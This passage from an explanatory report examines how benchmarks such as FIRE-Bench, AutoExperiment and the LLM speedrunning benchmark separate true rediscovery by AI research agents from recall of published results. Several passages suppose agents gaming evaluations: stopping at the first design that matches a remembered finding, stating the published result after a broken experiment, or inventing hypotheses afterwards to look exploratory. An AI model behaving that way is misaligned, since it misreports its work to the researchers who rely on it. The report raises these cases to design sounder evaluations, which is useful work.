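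An evaluator could calibrate a replication test in a similar way. They would choose half of a set of papers at random, train an open model further on those papers and their repositories, and test an agent built on that model on both halves. Because the split is random, the halves should not differ systematically in difficulty or topic. The result might not carry over to commercial models, since concentrated training on a few papers could cause stronger memorization than ordinary training on the web.

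## Withholding the finding and asking the agent to reach it again

In a rediscovery task, evaluators withhold the finding from the material they give the agent, so the agent can't copy it from there. FIRE-Bench tests agents this way on machine learning papers. Other researchers withhold only part of the published work, or try to remove the knowledge from the model.

### How FIRE-Bench turns a finding into a question

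Wang and colleagues based their core tasks on 30 papers about how language models behave, mostly from leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. The papers use public data and models, and their main experiments run within a day on modest hardware. Ten more tasks cover computer vision and the analysis of neural networks.

GPT-5 Pro arranges each paper's argument as a tree. The root is the paper's broadest question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is one experiment with its figure or table. The team then picks the leaf for a main result and gives the agent the question one level above it, the datasets and the evaluation criteria. It withholds the authors' design, code and conclusion.

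In one task, the agent has to find out how self-correction affects language models' performance on mathematics, common sense and multi-step questions. The prompt names three datasets, two models and a metric, and allows 300 calls to each model. The agent has to decide what counts as self-correction, how many rounds to run and what to compare.

When the agent finishes, GPT-5.2 splits its conclusion and the published finding into individual claims and compares them. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports. The share of the paper's claims that the agent reached is $R$, which statisticians call recall, although it has nothing to do with memory. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

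$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the paper supports three of an agent's four claims, and those three cover half of the paper's claims, then $P = 0.75$, $R = 0.5$ and $F_1 = 0.6$. FIRE-Bench reports the $F_1$ score as 60.

Wang and colleagues checked the splitting step against human annotators and found an F1 of 0.89. Their printed examples suggest this check was lenient. In one, advice to put key content first counts as a match for the human's claim that accuracy recovers slightly when the relevant document comes last.

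### Scores and failures

The table gives averages over the 30 core tasks, with three runs per task.

| Agent | Model | $P$ | $R$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands | o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

Most of these runs took place in August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The three agents the team tested averaged between 13 and 30 on the ten additional tasks.

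Agents did best when the experiment was easy to work out from the question and worst when they had to design a control. In one paper, researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. They removed every racial indicator from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents added labels to notes that still contained other demographic clues. No agent scored above 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero.

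Across all tasks, most errors came from planning the research or drawing conclusions. Of each agent's claims that the papers did not support, the team classified 42% to 71% as contradicting the published finding and only 5% to 11% as plausible alternatives.

The contradictions and the variation between runs are both evidence that these agents were not simply reciting findings. Claude Code averaged 66.7 on one task with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would give. A model that reliably remembered the answer and reported it regardless of its data should have been more consistent. However, neither observation shows how the agents reached the right answer in successful runs.

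### Papers before and after the cutoff

Wang and colleagues also compared scores on papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs at each of three difficulty levels. They rated difficulty by how many stages a study needs, how carefully it has to control for other causes, and how complex its analysis is. The comparison covers only the two OpenHands agents. The number of papers is in brackets.

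| Model | Difficulty | F1 before cutoff | F1 after cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | +16.8 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | −1.7 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | −9.4 |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) | +21.4 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) | −8.4 |

The team found no consistent advantage on the earlier papers. They say this suggests there is no strong contamination but does not prove there is none, because the cutoffs are approximate, the groups are small and nobody outside the companies knows what is in the training data.

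The groups are too small to rule out a large effect. The average difference, weighted by the number of papers at each level, is about 0 points for o4-mini and 7 points for GPT-5. If the spreads Wang and colleagues report are standard deviations between papers, GPT-5's estimate has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so an advantage of 20 points would be compatible with the data. Adding the ten extra tasks reduces GPT-5's gap on medium tasks to 6.9 points but widens o4-mini's gap on easy ones to 22.5.

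Some papers also seem to be in the wrong group. The average for easy papers after o4-mini's June 2024 cutoff matches the individual task scores only if the group includes *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. That paper appeared at a conference in July 2024 but had been public as a preprint since May 2023.

The data would also allow the two-model comparison from the previous section, because nine papers fall between the two models' cutoffs. Wang and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5's lead over o4-mini was larger on those nine.

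### Does running the experiment rule out recall?

Wang and colleagues also argue that the design of the task limits how much recall can help, because even an agent whose model has seen the paper must write correct code, run it and draw conclusions from the output.

The instructions ask the agent to base its conclusion on its own output, but the scoring does not check whether it did. GPT-5.2 only compares the conclusion with the paper, so an agent that ran a broken experiment and then stated the published finding would get full marks. The team read agents' logs to classify errors, but only for wrong and missing claims.

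Some questions also suggest their own answers. One asks whether adding more model-generated detail to simulated people "systematically" makes the simulation less accurate. All four agents scored at least 58.6 on this task, and Codex scored 88.6. An agent could answer correctly by agreeing with the question, without remembering the paper or running any experiments.

Even in a proper experiment, a remembered finding can influence which comparison the agent makes and when it stops, as the first section described. For example, suppose an effect doesn't exist and each small trial shows the expected direction half the time by chance. An agent that runs one trial will report the effect 50% of the time. If it instead tries up to four designs and stops at the first result that agrees with the remembered finding, it will report the effect $1 - 0.5^4 = 94\%$ of the time without fabricating any data.

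An agent can also interpret noise in favour of the published result. Wang and colleagues quote one agent's conclusion for the task based on *Lost in the Middle*, which found that models use information best at the start or end of a long input. The agent placed the relevant document at each of 20 positions. Accuracy was 53.4% for the first five positions, 42.7% for the middle five and 45.1% for the last five. The agent reported a "mild rebound" at the end, although its own test gave $z = 1.08$, which means a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 28% of the time.

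The agent may have remembered the finding or just described its numbers, and it did say that the difference was not significant. But the scoring encourages this reading. In another case, the team classed an agent's conclusion that accuracy falls at later positions as a failure of analysis because the agent had not noticed a slight recovery at the end.

### Evidence that would separate the cases

The most informative runs are those in which the agent's own data disagree with the paper.

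| The agent's data | Conclusion agrees with the paper | Conclusion disagrees with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Support the paper | Could be recall or experiment | The agent misread its data |
| Contradict the paper | Suggests recall or a guess | The conclusion follows the experiment |

FIRE-Bench gives credit for everything in the middle column and nothing in the last, so it penalises agents that honestly report a result different from the published one.

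In the medical task, for example, one agent made five versions of each of 100 patients' notes, differing only in the race label. It found no significant differences, with identical predictions in about 80% of comparisons, and concluded, contrary to the published finding, that GPT-3.5 had not favoured or disfavoured any group. In their error analysis, Wang and colleagues treat a similar null conclusion as a mistake caused by leaving racial clues in the notes, but this agent states that it removed them. Its experiment was weak for another reason, since it could use only 182 of GPT-3.5's 500 replies and may have missed a real difference, but it did draw its conclusion from its data.

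An evaluator could check whether a conclusion follows from the logged outputs by replacing the names of the experimental conditions with neutral labels and giving the results to a judge that doesn't know which paper the agent is replicating. The judge would write its own conclusion, and the evaluator would compare it with the agent's. If the agent claims an effect that the judge can't find in the results, the claim probably didn't come from them.

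Failed hypotheses are also evidence of rediscovery. An evaluator could require the agent to record a prediction before each experiment. A log in which the agent predicted one result, got another and revised its hypothesis is hard to explain by recall. If the first prediction matches the paper in almost every run, the model may already know the finding, or the finding may be easy to guess. An agent could invent hypotheses afterwards to make its work look more exploratory, so the predictions need timestamps that the agent can't alter.

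The counterfactual test from the first section is also easier to run on FIRE-Bench than on most replications, because in many of its tasks the agent studies an existing language model through software that the evaluators supply. For *Lost in the Middle*, the evaluators could alter that software so that it secretly moves documents from the start of the input to the middle before passing them to the model. The agent would then see low accuracy at the start. If it still reported high accuracy there, it would not be following its data. The evaluators would have to prevent the agent from reading the altered software.

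### Removing the authors' code piece by piece

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that varies how much of a published paper's code it withholds. Kim and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The benchmark uses four papers that other researchers had already replicated, and the team selected 85 important functions, averaging 26 lines each, from the papers' repositories.

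In each task, the team deletes the contents of $n$ functions. The agent receives the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report the results. The task would be reproduction if $n = 0$ and close to replication if every function were removed. An agent passes if all its results are within 5% of those from the original code.

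| Model | One function removed | Two functions removed | Two, if successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

By $n = 5$, most models had almost no successes. Much of the steep fall that Kim and colleagues emphasise follows from multiplying probabilities. If an agent gets one function right 36.5% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will get two right 13.3% of the time and five right 0.6% of the time. The last column of the table shows the square of each model's success rate. The measured rates are somewhat lower, so combining several functions seems to add some difficulty.

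The fall also suggests that these models had not memorised the repositories, because a model that had could fill in five functions almost as easily as one. That conclusion applies only to models from 2024 and early 2025, and the team did not test directly for recall.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o worked without the paper. With one function missing, it succeeded 34.1% of the time, compared with 35.3% when it had the paper. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer the missing function from the code around it. That code could also have prompted the model to recall the original. With four functions missing ($n = 4$), the agent without the paper failed every time. This result fits both explanations, because removing more code leaves less to infer from and fewer cues for memory.

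AutoExperiment guards against recalled results in one way that its paper doesn't mention. It shortens some experiments to save time, for example by reducing the number of training steps, and compares the agent's results with those from the original code under the same shortened settings. The correct answer is then often a number that no paper has published, so a remembered value would fail.

### Repeating improvements with and without hints

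In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) varied the description of the solution instead of the code. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives the agent the program behind one record and asks it to match the next. The agent may also receive hints in the form of pseudocode, a description in plain text or a short paper. If the old record takes $t_i$ seconds, the next record $t_{i+1}$ and the agent's program $t'_{i+1}$, the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers is

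$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}.$$

For example, if the old record is 600 seconds, the next record is 500 and the agent reaches 540, it has recovered 60% of the improvement. As in MLE-bench, remembering only the published score doesn't help.

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human improvement on average. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered 40% to 43%, depending on how the agent searched for solutions. With all three hints, it recovered 24% to 46%. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried to implement complex changes and introduced bugs.

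The condition without hints is a limited test for recall. If the models could recall the next record's code unprompted, they should have recovered far more of the speedup. But a hint can also help a model recall code it could not produce unprompted, so the gain from hints may reflect some memory as well as skill at following instructions. Agents did worse on later records, possibly because those records are harder or because the models had seen less about them.

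Zhao, Magka and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the records in training and that the study did not separate memorisation from generalisation. They did measure how similar the agents' programs were to the human ones, by comparing numerical representations of the code. When agents had no hints, a close match to the next record would be a warning sign of recall. DeepSeek-R1's programs often hardly differed from the old record, so the model was usually not reproducing the next one.

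The team also tested whether missing knowledge explained a failure on the twelfth record. That record relies on FlexAttention, a software module released in August 2024, possibly after the models' training cutoffs. With its documentation added to the prompt, o3-mini's recovered share fell from 10% to 6%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 9% to 7%. Reading about a tool is evidently not the same as having learned it in training, which is a reason to expect recalled methods to help more than supplied ones.

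### Removing the knowledge from the model

All these designs withhold information from the agent's materials but leave the model unchanged. Robert Yang proposed a more direct test in *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025). An evaluator would first use further training, called unlearning, to make the model forget a result and everything that leads directly to it. The model would then have to derive the result again from more basic tools, and a proof checker or a hidden set of tests would verify its answer.

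Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* with 20 standard algorithms, including Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes through a network. To unlearn an algorithm, the model answers questions about it, and another model rewards answers that are readable but reveal nothing about the algorithm. Training on other code and mathematics problems helps preserve the model's general abilities.

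The model then receives a programming problem that requires the algorithm. It can run code and revise its solution after a failure. A solution succeeds if it passes all the tests within a time limit based on the original algorithm's efficiency. The table shows the average success rate in percent over 128 attempts per algorithm.

| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After, with step-by-step hints |
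|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 73.2 |

Without hints, all three models failed to recover the same nine of the 20 algorithms. Hints restored most of the lost performance, so the models could still write the code once they knew the idea.

#### Traces of the algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues warn that unlearning doesn't guarantee complete removal. When they questioned the models about each algorithm after unlearning, on average 90% to 96% of the replies revealed nothing. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the figure was only 72% to 82%.

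Remaining traces of the algorithms may have helped the model recover them. Questioning Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed no trace of ten of the algorithms, and the model recovered three of those. It recovered seven of the other ten. A difference this large could be due to chance, and simple algorithms may be both harder to erase and easier to reinvent. Still, the successes can't all count as rediscovery, because the model retained traces of seven of the algorithms it recovered.

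Unlearning also changed more than the model's knowledge of the algorithm. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, so some of its failures may reflect general damage. But its success rate on the Dijkstra problems rose from 52% to 88%, possibly because it had previously relied on a standard version of the algorithm that was too slow for this task. The team treats the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent the algorithms. The true limit could be higher or lower, because general damage reduces the success rate while remaining traces of the algorithm increase it.

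In a simpler intervention, the team left the models' weights unchanged and stopped the models from writing the tokens that begin algorithms' names. Across four models, including two larger ones, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate on Stoer–Wagner, an algorithm for splitting a network at its weakest point, fell from 69.5% to zero. Scores on general programming and mathematics tests fell by only 3.7 and 6.0 points, so the side effects of blocking common tokens do not fully explain the loss.

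The models still had the knowledge, but without the name they often failed to retrieve it. An evaluator could do the same in a replication task by blocking the names of a paper's method and authors, although this requires control over how the model generates text. Making a model unlearn an empirical finding would be harder, because later papers often repeat it in different words.

#### Models trained only on older text

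Training a model on text from before a discovery avoids having to erase anything. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Training took 90 hours on eight GPUs and cost an estimated $1,440. The model imitated the period's style well, but its writing was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models by how well they predict text from before and after their cutoffs. It measures this in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, scores 1.24 on earlier text and 1.60 on later text. This gap is consistent with a model that has not seen later writing, but it does not prove that no later text got into the training data, because language and subject matter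 also change over time.

These figures measure text prediction, not rediscovery. Testing rediscovery would mean asking such a model for a result found after its cutoff, but a model as small as GPT-1914 is unlikely to manage the reasoning. For a recent machine learning finding, the cutoff would have to be late enough for the model to learn modern programming but early enough to exclude the paper and the preprints that led to it.
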